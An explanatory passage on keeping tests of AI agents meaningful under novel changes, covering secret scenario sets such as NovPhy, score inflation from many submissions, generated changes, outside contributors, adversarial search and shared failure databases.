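Keeping the changes secret prevents developers from training on them directly, but hiding only their timing does not. *NovPhy* (2023) contains 40 altered scenarios based on the video game Angry Birds, and in one of its settings the agents don't know when the alterations will begin. A developer who has the scenarios could still prepare an agent for all 40.

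Even secret changes gradually become less useful as a test if developers can submit many versions and see the scores. Suppose 20 versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 80% and play 100 test episodes. The best version will score about 87% on average by chance alone. A tester can limit the number of attempts and use a new set of changes for the final score.

A program can also generate new changes for every evaluation, so there is no fixed list to memorise. However, the changes will all belong to the family that its programmer defined, so a generator that varies friction will never swap the keys. Asking people who didn't build the agent to write some of the changes brings in different ideas. A new search against the finished agent, as in the Go experiments, can also find weaknesses that its developers didn't prepare for.

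Records of real failures are another source. Zhou and colleagues linked each of their 22 kinds of change to a documented fault, often from a bug report, so they didn't have to imagine everything themselves. Jin and Lee suggest a shared database of AI failures, like the one security researchers keep for software vulnerabilities. Developers could use it to fix known problems, but they could also train on every entry, so testers would still need new changes to find out whether the fixes work on problems outside the database.
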